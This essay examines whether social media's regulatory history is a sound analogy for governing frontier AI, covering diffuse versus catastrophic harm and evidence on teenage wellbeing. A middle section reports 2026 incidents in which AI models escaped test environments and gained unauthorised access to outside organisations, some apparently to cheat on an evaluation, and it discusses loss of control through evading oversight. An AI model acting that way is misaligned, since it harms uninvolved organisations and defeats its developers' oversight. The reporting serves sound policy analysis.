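# Social media as an analogy for governing frontier AI: where it fits and where it fails

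## The two technologies and the argument that links them

Many legislators, researchers and former technology executives argue that governments regulated social media too late and should not repeat the delay with artificial intelligence (AI). Others respond that light regulation of the internet was good policy, or that the two technologies are too different for the history of one to guide the other. The dispute mainly concerns frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them.

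### Social media and its regulation

A social media platform hosts, ranks and distributes what its users post. Most platforms are free to use and earn their money from advertisers. Facebook (2006) announced on 26 September that anyone with a valid email address could join. Until then, new members had needed an address from a supported school, company, organisation or public body. According to ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), a commentary from a Washington technology policy think tank, Facebook had a billion monthly users by 2012, and more than half of the world's population used social media by 2024.

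The platforms grew up under permissive law. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of what others post, and in 1998 it added a safe harbour for copyright claims. Congress also tried to keep indecent material away from minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down part of that law in 1997. *The Regulated End of Internet Law* (2020), a chapter on the field's first 25 years, uses this record to argue that the unfiltered American internet came about partly by accident, through the courts, and not simply because Congress chose to leave it alone. Either way, intermediaries (services that carry or host what other people say) had little legal responsibility for that speech.

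The same chapter dates the shift from self-regulation towards state intervention to 2018 and finds it strongest in the European Union. Flew and Su (2022) trace the change to a series of public shocks, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and the false news that circulated around the 2016 US election. They cite an estimate of more than 100 public inquiries into digital platforms by mid-2021. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online intermediaries and is strictest for very large platforms and search engines. Afina, Buchser and colleagues (2024) compared 55 laws and bills from around the world in *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* and found that 71 per cent imposed fines and only 16 per cent required an independent audit. Most of these rules concerned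 the removal of particular content, and few covered the systems that spread it.

Congress passed nothing comparable, and in the United States the pressure came from state governments and the courts. On 26 August 2026, nearly twenty years after Facebook opened to the public, its owner Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement that ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). The main agreement covers 47 states and, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), would set court-enforceable limits on how Meta treats young users. Elsewhere, governments have begun to ban platforms from serving children at all, which the online magazine Tech Policy Press describes as a reaction thirty years in the making.

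### Frontier AI, from training to release

A general-purpose model can write, translate, program, analyse images and operate other software. Companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Some scholars include danger in the definition of frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines it as highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Defining the term by capability alone leaves open how dangerous the models are, which is one of the points in dispute.

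Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, code and images. The model predicts missing pieces of this data or the pieces that come next, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, to improve the predictions. This stage uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the processing power it uses is called compute. Further training on example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The developer then tests the model, often under a safety framework, which is the developer's own written policy on which dangers to test for and what to do when it finds them.

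Developers usually release a model through an app or through a paid API that other companies' software can use. The developer keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

This sequence lets governments regulate frontier AI at an earlier stage than they could have regulated social media. Facebook could do little harm before people joined it, so early regulation could only have meant regulation while it had few users. A frontier model has its abilities before the public uses it, so a government can attach duties to training, testing or release, as well as to use.

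AI is already subject to some laws. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects from deepfakes and biased decision systems to rogue AI, and Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call them all "AI legislation".

### The argument

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI with the admission, which Tech Policy Press recorded, that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, told Semafor in 2026 that "we made this mistake with social media companies" who had promised to change the world. A former policy executive at Twitter and Meta, writing in Fortune (2025), put the stress on timing: by the time governments tried to regulate, the platforms were too big and too embedded. Put as premises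 and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Social media did serious harm to its users and to public life.
2. Governments could have prevented much of that harm by regulating earlier.
3. They waited until the platforms had become so large and so embedded that regulation cost more and achieved less.
4. Frontier AI resembles social media in whatever made the waiting costly.
5. Governments should therefore regulate frontier AI now, before its harms have fully appeared.

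The conclusion is a call for anticipatory regulation: rules that come before anyone has shown the harm they address to occur.

Each premise needs a different kind of support. The first is a claim about evidence, and Semafor found that American politicians almost unanimously accept it, even though some of the research on children and technology remains contested. The second is a claim about what would have happened under a different history, which nobody can test directly. The Meta settlement refutes the strong version of the third, that a government which waits loses control for good, since 47 states have now obtained enforceable limits from one of the largest platforms. It fits the weaker version well, because the limits arrived after a generation of teenagers had grown up without them. In Huamani and Ortutay's *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), the paediatric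 researcher Dana Suskind drew that lesson, objecting to releasing a product on a population and only then finding out whether it does harm.

Most of the disagreement about the analogy is over the fourth premise, which takes the argument from the past to the future. The argument also depends on a premise its supporters seldom state, that early rules would do less damage than delay. A Washington Examiner contributor draws the opposite lesson from the same history and says it is wrong to consider the light-touch approach to the internet a mistake. ITIF rejects the comparison itself as a "false equivalency".

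People who share the conclusion often want different laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy seek age restrictions, and criminal penalties for companies whose AI products engage minors sexually or steer them towards self-harm. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), written by a co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, concentrates on outside audits, privacy law and mental health. A duty to test a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks would be another kind of law, and the history of Instagram supports it much less than it supports an age limit on chatbots.

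### Five shared attributes and four choices

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier have made the most detailed case for the fourth premise. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), they name five attributes through which social media harmed society and find all five in AI.

| Attribute | In social media | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Platforms live on advertising, so they put engagement first | Developers will face pressure to place adverts inside conversations, where users will struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one |
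| Surveillance | Targeted adverts reward platforms for collecting personal data | A personal assistant works best when it knows everything about its user |
| Virality | Ranking favours posts that provoke, and false claims spread widely | Models produce falsehoods cheaply, and automated accounts pass them on |
| Lock-in | Users stay because their friends are there and their data is hard to move | An assistant that has learnt its user's habits is hard to give up |
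| Monopolisation | A few firms become dominant, and lock-in keeps them so | Established technology giants fund and influence the leading newcomers |

Two economic ideas underlie the last two rows. A network effect is the increase in a product's value to each user as more people use it, and a switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a rival. Sanders and Schneier conclude that "it's not too late" for AI. They regard antitrust law as the strongest tool governments have over technology companies, and they also propose data portability rules, AI tools built by governments for the public, and limits on advertising.

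Much of the right-hand column was a forecast when they wrote it, and some of the attributes matter more than others. Four of them describe a consumer business model more than they describe the technology. The same model can power a free chatbot that carries adverts and a programming tool that a bank pays for, and only the chatbot has much in common with Facebook. AI output goes viral largely through social media platforms, as in their example of a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts, apparently run with ChatGPT, that researchers at Indiana University uncovered. The five attributes make a good case about consumer chatbots, but none of them covers the graver fears about frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

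Their later essay, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), moves from attributes to decisions. Sanders and Schneier treat Facebook's opening in 2006 as a pivotal moment, when millions signed up for a free service that made money only from their attention and data. They set out four choices that society got wrong then and faces again now. Courts and executive agencies must decide whether rules that bind people still apply when a machine acts, as when Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot had promised a customer. Congress must decide on privacy, including a right for users to move their personal data between AI services. States can tax AI companies to pay for harms to the public, much as Maryland taxes digital advertising. Users can choose alternatives to the large companies' products, such as Apertus, a public model from Switzerland. Governments and citizens can make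 all four choices whether or not AI resembles social media. Sanders and Schneier use the comparison to argue that the choices are urgent, because consolidated power will at some point make them impossible.

### What an analogy can and cannot do

Such comparisons influence policy even when nobody examines them. In *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "weapon" and "the new electricity", and traced how they shape research, political agendas and court rulings. The American military's practice of calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land, sea and air, helped bring about a separate Cyber Command. But the effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour policing than those who read it described as a "virus", but most people in both groups favoured policing.

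Maas warns that an analogy can miss a key trait of the new technology or suggest one it lacks, that it can stop people from studying the technology on its own terms, and that choosing one analogy hides the others. There are many others for AI. Rao (2026) reported in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the researchers whom journalists call the godfathers of AI wants governments to treat it like medicine or aviation. Regulators in those fields require proof of safety before a product reaches the public, so that comparison supports early rules without relying on regret over Facebook.

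How similar two technologies must be for an analogy to hold depends on how the analogy is used. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, against the common objection that software and warheads have too little in common. The objection holds for transferring a policy directly, which does require close similarity. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", named after the agency that inspects nuclear sites, stress that inspectors cannot track software as they track uranium. A warning requires less similarity. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty that would freeze one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. An analogy needs the least similarity when it only widens what people are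 willing to consider. Statesmen once seriously discussed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities, so a similar idea for AI is at least open to discussion.

The social media comparison serves all three purposes. The Meta settlement shows how a rule for social media can fail when applied to AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Huamani and Ortutay that a two-hour daily limit or a night-time curfew suits AI poorly because teenagers also use it for tutoring and homework. Belli's point about audits is a warning, because platforms opened their data to outside researchers voluntarily and could withdraw access at any time. The bans on social media for children have made strict age limits for chatbots easier to propose.

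A lesson from social media applies to frontier AI if the cause behind it is also present there, regardless of how similar the two technologies are overall. Even the warning that delay was harmful applies only if whatever made delay harmful is at work again. For example, users cannot easily leave a dominant social media service. On Facebook, a large part of the cause is that their friends are there. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a contract has no friends inside it, so a remedy that lets people message across rival networks would accomplish nothing. If users of AI assistants do become stuck, the cause will be different, perhaps the personal history that the assistant has stored, and the remedy must address that.

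The test has limits. Social media is a single case, with no record of how events would have gone under other policies. Scholars who work with the nuclear precedent raise the same difficulty. Causes can also be partly present. If a cause is absent, the lesson from social media no longer applies, but AI may still do the same harm, or a worse one, in a different way.

A cause may be present in one part of the comparison and absent in the next, so the parts need separate treatment:

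- harm: whether it is diffuse (spread thinly over very many people and built up over time) or catastrophic (very large, from one event or a short chain of events), and whether later action can undo it at a realistic cost
- evidence: how and when the harm becomes known, and what governments can justify before then
- pace: how fast the technology changes, and how fast law follows
- concentration: why a few companies dominate
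- levers: what governments can physically or legally control
- responsibility: who answers in law for what a system says or does
- incentives: what the companies earn by holding their users' attention
- scrutiny: who outside the companies can examine their products and data
- rivalry: how competition between nations affects the willingness to regulate

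## How each technology does harm, and whether the harm can be undone

Most of the harm that critics attribute to social media is diffuse, so no single event shows it. The graver fears about frontier AI are of catastrophes, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical infrastructure. A government that notices diffuse harm late can often still reduce it, but it may not be able to after a catastrophe, because some harm is irreversible, meaning that later action cannot realistically undo it.

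### Social media: small changes in many people

A platform has more posts than any user could read, so its software ranks them. For each post, the software estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed. This is a form of engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to maximise how long users spend on it, how much they click or how often they come back. If anxious users scroll longer, the ranking will favour posts that make them anxious, unless the company corrects for it.

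A single session on social media changes little. A teenager who stays on an app ten extra minutes at bedtime is slightly more tired the next day, but ten minutes every night add up to about 60 hours of lost sleep in a year. Hundreds of millions of people use the same product, so a change too small for most to notice can still matter for a population.

A small rise in average distress can leave many more people needing help. Suppose distress scores in a population follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and doctors consider anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average to need help. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. On this curve, 6.7 per cent of people score above that cut-off. If a platform raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 1.4 standard deviations above the new average, and 8.1 per cent of people score above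 it. That is 1.4 million more people for every 100 million users. The shift of 0.1 is only an illustration, and researchers dispute how large the real effect is.

An average can also hide an uneven effect. If the platform has no effect on 90 per cent of users but raises distress among the other 10 per cent by one standard deviation, the average still rises by 0.1 standard deviations. But 9.1 per cent of users are now above the cut-off, which is 2.4 million more per 100 million users.

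Harm of this kind is hard to trace to its cause. When a platform raises everyone's score equally, about one in six of the people above the cut-off are there because of it, and doctors cannot tell which ones. A study comparing users with non-users would need nearly 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, even if the groups were otherwise alike.

Distress caused by social media is comparatively easy to reduce once people accept that it exists, because the company runs the ranking software on its own servers and can change the weights whenever it chooses. If the distress depends on current use, distress scores should fall back when the product changes. Some users will still have lost years of sleep or schooling, and a few may have died, so changing the product can correct the harm across the population but can't undo it for every user.

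### Frontier AI: misuse and loss of control

The main routes to catastrophe from frontier AI work differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, distinguishes malicious use of a model, such as for cyberattacks or biological weapons, from malfunctions of the model itself. The most serious malfunction it covers is loss of control.

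The harm from misuse depends little on the average user. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the assessment. If one in ten million of them wanted to carry out a mass attack, that would be 70 people, and a single success could be enough. The natural remedy for a diffuse harm is to make the product slightly better for the typical user, but that would not stop these 70 people.

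There is strong evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. In November 2025 a developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, leaving people to make only the critical decisions. Until then, AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more. Engineers can repair much of the damage from a cyberattack, including a disabled power grid, but they cannot undo the deaths of patients whose hospital lost electricity.

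A biological attack would be harder to contain, because an infectious disease keeps spreading after the attacker stops. One study found that a model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. But success on a test does not show that an attacker could succeed in a laboratory, which also takes equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Some experts think these obstacles remain large. If a developer published the weights of a model that removed them, the developer could not recall the copies.

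Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition therefore makes irreversibility, or something close to it, part of the harm. Bengio and colleagues name three things that must coincide:

- the system has the abilities to undermine human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans
- it tends to use those abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend
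- people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do serious damage

The tendency can arise without malice. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learnt a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. A similar mistake could be very serious in a system that manages critical infrastructure.

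### The agent incidents of 2026

That assessment covers evidence from before December 2025. At that time, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world case in which general-purpose AI had carried out a complete cyberattack, and they judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. Events in summer 2026 made the statement about cyberattacks outdated.

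On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted material online.

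Anthropic then searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model, given a security exercise with a fictional scenario, reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and the earliest dated from April, Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Two of the three organisations said they had not noticed the activity before.

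In these incidents, models pursued an assigned goal by means their developers had not intended, and affected organisations that had no part in the tests. The incidents were not loss of control in the sense defined above. The companies could still investigate what their models had done, and OpenAI and Hugging Face worked together on the repairs. But Anthropic's three cases went unreported for up to three months, so even a distinct event can stay hidden if nobody looks for it.

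The models caused this harm while their developers were testing them, so a legal duty that began only at public release would not have covered any tests of unreleased models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing.

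### Why trial and error works for some harms only

Governments regulate many products by trial and error. They let people use the product, watch for harm, and change the rules when they find it. This works if harm appears while it is still limited and if removing the cause stops it. Ranking for engagement meets the second condition fairly well but only partly meets the first, because a diffuse harm can become large before anyone has measured it. Delay is then harmful, but governments can still learn from the mistake and correct it.

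There is much less to learn from when catastrophes are rare. Suppose that a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that one year does not affect the next. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent over ten years and 26 per cent over thirty. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same, but it will grow if models become more capable faster than safeguards improve.

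Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the technology was safe. The chance of such a run is 90.4 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent and 99 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so it barely helps distinguish a serious risk from one ten times smaller. It would take almost 300 years without a disaster to reject the 1 per cent figure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Near misses and laboratory tests can provide better evidence, so the 2026 incidents are valuable even though they did limited damage.

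The size of a possible loss matters as well as its probability. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument about this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of a normal curve, probability falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. The chance of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 740 on a normal curve, and the chance of one more than six above is about 1 in a billion. In a fat tail, probability falls much more slowly. If doubling the size of the outcome only cuts its chance to a quarter, the same step from three to six takes the chance from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 3,000.

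Weitzman argued that ignorance can make a tail fat. Nobody has observed extreme warming in modern times, so scientists are unsure even how widely the possible outcomes spread. Averaging over the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under any single best estimate. Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that a given loss hurts people more when they are poorer. Expected harm can then grow without limit as worse outcomes are included, even though those outcomes are increasingly rare. The worst cases dominate the calculation, so an analysis that leaves them out as improbable gives the wrong answer.

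William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result depends on special assumptions, including one that treats the loss of the last remaining consumption as infinitely bad. Weitzman accepted that the infinity was not meant literally and that any real calculation needs an upper limit on the loss. The answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen. The argument applies to AI to the extent that the worst outcomes are extreme and there is little data about them. It cannot prove that the tail for AI is fat, and it gives no way to rank AI against other technologies whose worst cases are also frightening and poorly understood.

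Legal scholar Noam Kolt applies similar reasoning to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. A black swan, a term popularized by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI is likely to produce such events because new abilities can appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and because testers discover only the abilities they look for. Kolt also expects markets to give developers too little incentive to address the danger, because developers compete to build the most capable system and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster that affected society as a whole.

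Although social media and AI do different kinds of harm, companies in both industries have too little reason to prevent it, because people outside the company bear much of the cost. A platform does not compensate its users for lost sleep, and an AI company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, since a company can lose no more than it owns.

Kolt proposes five principles for regulation. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several different strategies that are unlikely to fail together, choose strategies that can grow with the technology, keep testing new ones, and give more weight to worst cases in cost-benefit analysis. They would still learn by trial and error, but by testing their own rules rather than waiting for a disaster.

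### Mass violence in Myanmar

The contrast between diffuse social media harm and catastrophic AI harm has exceptions. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked security posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission reported that an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

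The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hatred in a country where "for most users, Facebook is the Internet". It called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook removed the account of the army's commander-in-chief in August 2018, a year after the campaign began and too late to help people who had already died.

How much Facebook contributed is harder to establish. Soldiers carried out the killings, and the persecution of the Rohingya began decades before the company existed. The mission asked for an independent investigation into how far Facebook posts had led to violence. But hateful posts had circulated for years, each one minor by itself, in a country where the army was ready to act on the hatred. So even if Facebook was not the main cause, the case shows that social media can contribute to catastrophic and irreversible harm through the same gradual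 process that produces diffuse harm elsewhere.

The case of Myanmar makes the social media record more relevant to catastrophic AI risk, but only to the kind posed by systems that shape what a whole society reads. It supports early attention to those systems, especially where institutions are weak. It provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because ranking and moderation, which were central in Myanmar, would have almost no role in a laboratory.

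### Catastrophe by accumulation

AI may also do its gravest harm gradually. Discussion of the worst outcomes has usually focused on a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. Both concern existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens the systems society depends on until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

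Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism in four steps:

1. AI causes local disturbances, such as a wave of convincing false videos or a faulty automated trading system.
2. The disturbances spread, because economic, political and military systems depend on one another.
3. They reinforce each other. For example, governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which reduces trust and causes more unrest.
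4. Past some threshold, a shock that society could once have absorbed brings several of these systems down together.

Kasirzadeh compares this kind of harm to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect can be irreversible. In Kasirzadeh's imagined scenario for 2040, personalised propaganda has ruined public debate, attacks through household devices threaten power grids, mass surveillance has become normal, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Researchers usually class most of these problems as social or ethical and keep them apart from existential risk. If the hypothesis is right, a government that deals with them early also reduces the risk of a collapse.

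The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how likely a collapse is. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet say how close a society is to one. Societies also recover from many disturbances. The hypothesis allows for temporary recoveries, but it holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it, and whether that will happen is an empirical question.

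Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different gradual route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Culture could change in the same way, as AI produces more of the stories, arguments and companionship through which people form their values. This could happen without any system rebelling or escaping, because each company and government can replace people for sensible local reasons, and changes in one area increase the pressure in the others.

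*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) develops the part about culture. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but a gradual change in their values may feel like an ordinary change of mind, so they may never object to it. If so, even a slow harm can defeat trial and error, because the values of the people who would have to recognise the mistake have changed too.

This argument is hard to test. Cultures have always changed, and later generations often approve of changes that earlier ones would have hated. If a lack of complaints counts as a sign of capture, almost no observation could contradict the theory. Sahoo tries to solve this by proposing an index of how much widely consumed culture people create, select and discuss with one another without AI. Such an index could show that AI's share was growing, but showing that the growth was harmful would require a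 further argument.

Sahoo points to recommendation algorithms on social media as an early example of software shaping culture on a large scale. The analogy with social media therefore fits accumulative risk better than it fits weapons or loss of control. With both social media and AI, software affects very many people, companies gain from each step, and no single step seems to require a response. These conditions made delay harmful with social media. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in the institutions that would have to correct the harm, so the possible harm from AI is larger.

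### How speculative are the catastrophic routes?

Sceptics reply that the argument compares actual harms with imagined ones. No AI system has caused mass deaths, so nobody can calculate the yearly risk from past disasters. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, because they expect either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

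The objection is now weaker for cyberattacks than for the other routes, since criminals use AI in real operations and models have broken into outside systems without anyone telling them to go outside the test environment. The step from those intrusions to a disaster remains speculative. Past cyberattacks have been costly but mostly repairable, and defenders will have AI too.

The 2026 incidents offer evidence for both sides of the debate over loss of control. They confirm that models can act capably while disregarding intended limits, which sceptics could previously treat as a laboratory result. But the developers were still in charge when the incidents ended. OpenAI and Anthropic also both discovered and disclosed what had happened, which sceptics can cite in support of relying on monitoring. However, Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so the incidents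 are only limited evidence that monitoring will work in time against a more capable system.

Direct evidence is hardest to obtain for biological attacks. Researchers can measure what a model knows, but a realistic trial of whether it helps people make a weapon could break national security law or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. As a result, the public evidence doesn't settle whether practical obstacles will still stop people from making a weapon with a model's help. Some experts think they will, and some developers add safeguards because they cannot be sure.

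## What was shown about social media, and when

The argument for early AI rules starts from the premise that social media did serious harm. Researchers have tried for about twenty years to measure that harm, mostly by studying the mental health of teenagers and students. They still disagree about its size, and some doubt that social media explains much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. Courts and legislatures have acted despite this disagreement.

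### Surveys and the 0.4 per cent

Much of the early evidence came from national surveys that asked teenagers how they felt and how long they spent on screens. The surveys were so large that even a tiny correlation counted as statistically significant. Analysts could also choose which questions to combine, and ten questions about mood can produce 1,023 different averages, so two teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

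In January 2019 the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an attempt to deal with this problem using specification curve analysis, a method in which researchers map out the analyses they consider defensible and report the whole range of results. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter. The data covered 355,358 adolescents, most of them aged 12 to 18, from three American and British surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016. Teenagers who used more technology reported lower wellbeing on average, but technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

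The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. A teenager whose technology use was one standard deviation above average would typically score about 0.06 standard deviations below average on wellbeing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* points out that a teenager's screen time is therefore a very poor guide to how the teenager feels. The link could still matter across a whole population. The correlation also leaves the cause open. Screens may make teenagers unhappy, unhappy teenagers may spend more time on screens, or something else may cause both.

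The psychologist Jean Twenge, who believes the harm is large, argued that such studies understate it. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020), Twenge objected that several of them counted television as digital technology, although television has a weaker link with wellbeing and teenagers had been watching less of it since 2010. Some also controlled for things that screen time may change, such as exercise. If phones make teenagers unhappy partly by replacing exercise, comparing only teenagers who exercise equally removes that part of the harm from the result. Twenge also noted that teenagers who used no digital media were often slightly worse off than those who used about an hour a day, with wellbeing falling steadily beyond that, a pattern obscured by averaging over all users.

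### Taking the platform away

An experiment can separate cause from correlation. If researchers choose at random who gives up a platform, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference in mood is evidence that giving it up had an effect.

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues ran the first large experiment on leaving social media before the American midterm elections of 2018 and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. From roughly 1,700 Facebook users, they randomly selected some and paid them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The self-reported wellbeing of those who left improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

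A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measured the effect of five further weeks. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

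Mood improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group. The Facebook result was statistically solid. The Instagram result was significant by itself (p = 0.016) but not after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested (p = 0.14), which Reason magazine (2025) emphasised when the findings spread online. The improvement in the Instagram group seemed to come mainly from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so that finding is tentative and needs further study.

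Whether these effects are small depends on the comparison. A typical psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. An effect of 0.041 is about a ninth of the 0.37 standard deviations by which a separate index of young people's emotional state worsened between 2008 and 2022. But on the bell curve from the earlier illustration of diffuse harm, a shift of 0.06 would move about 800,000 people per 100 million across the line at which they need help.

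In the same trial, people who gave up Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent most of it there. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps more than with life offline. In a smaller trial, *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (2022), Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers capped students' use of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat at ten minutes a day. The students switched to messaging apps, and their wellbeing did not change. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) blocked all mobile internet on participants' phones for two weeks, in a trial with 467 people, and mental health improved. That result suggests total time online may matter more than any one platform, though it cannot isolate the effect of social media.

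None of these trials can show what happens when a whole community starts using social media. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closest in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened first to Harvard students in 2004 and then to other American colleges in stages. Students at many colleges were already answering a regular health survey, so the economists could compare the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting:

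effect = (change at colleges with Facebook) − (change at colleges without it)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the colleges alike, such as the economy. It is valid only if mental health at the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the evidence suggested that unfavourable comparisons with other students were a main reason. Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the product that harmed these students was very different from the one teenagers used a decade later.

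### Haidt and Odgers

The public dispute was sharpest in 2024, when the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation* and the psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed it critically in *Nature*.

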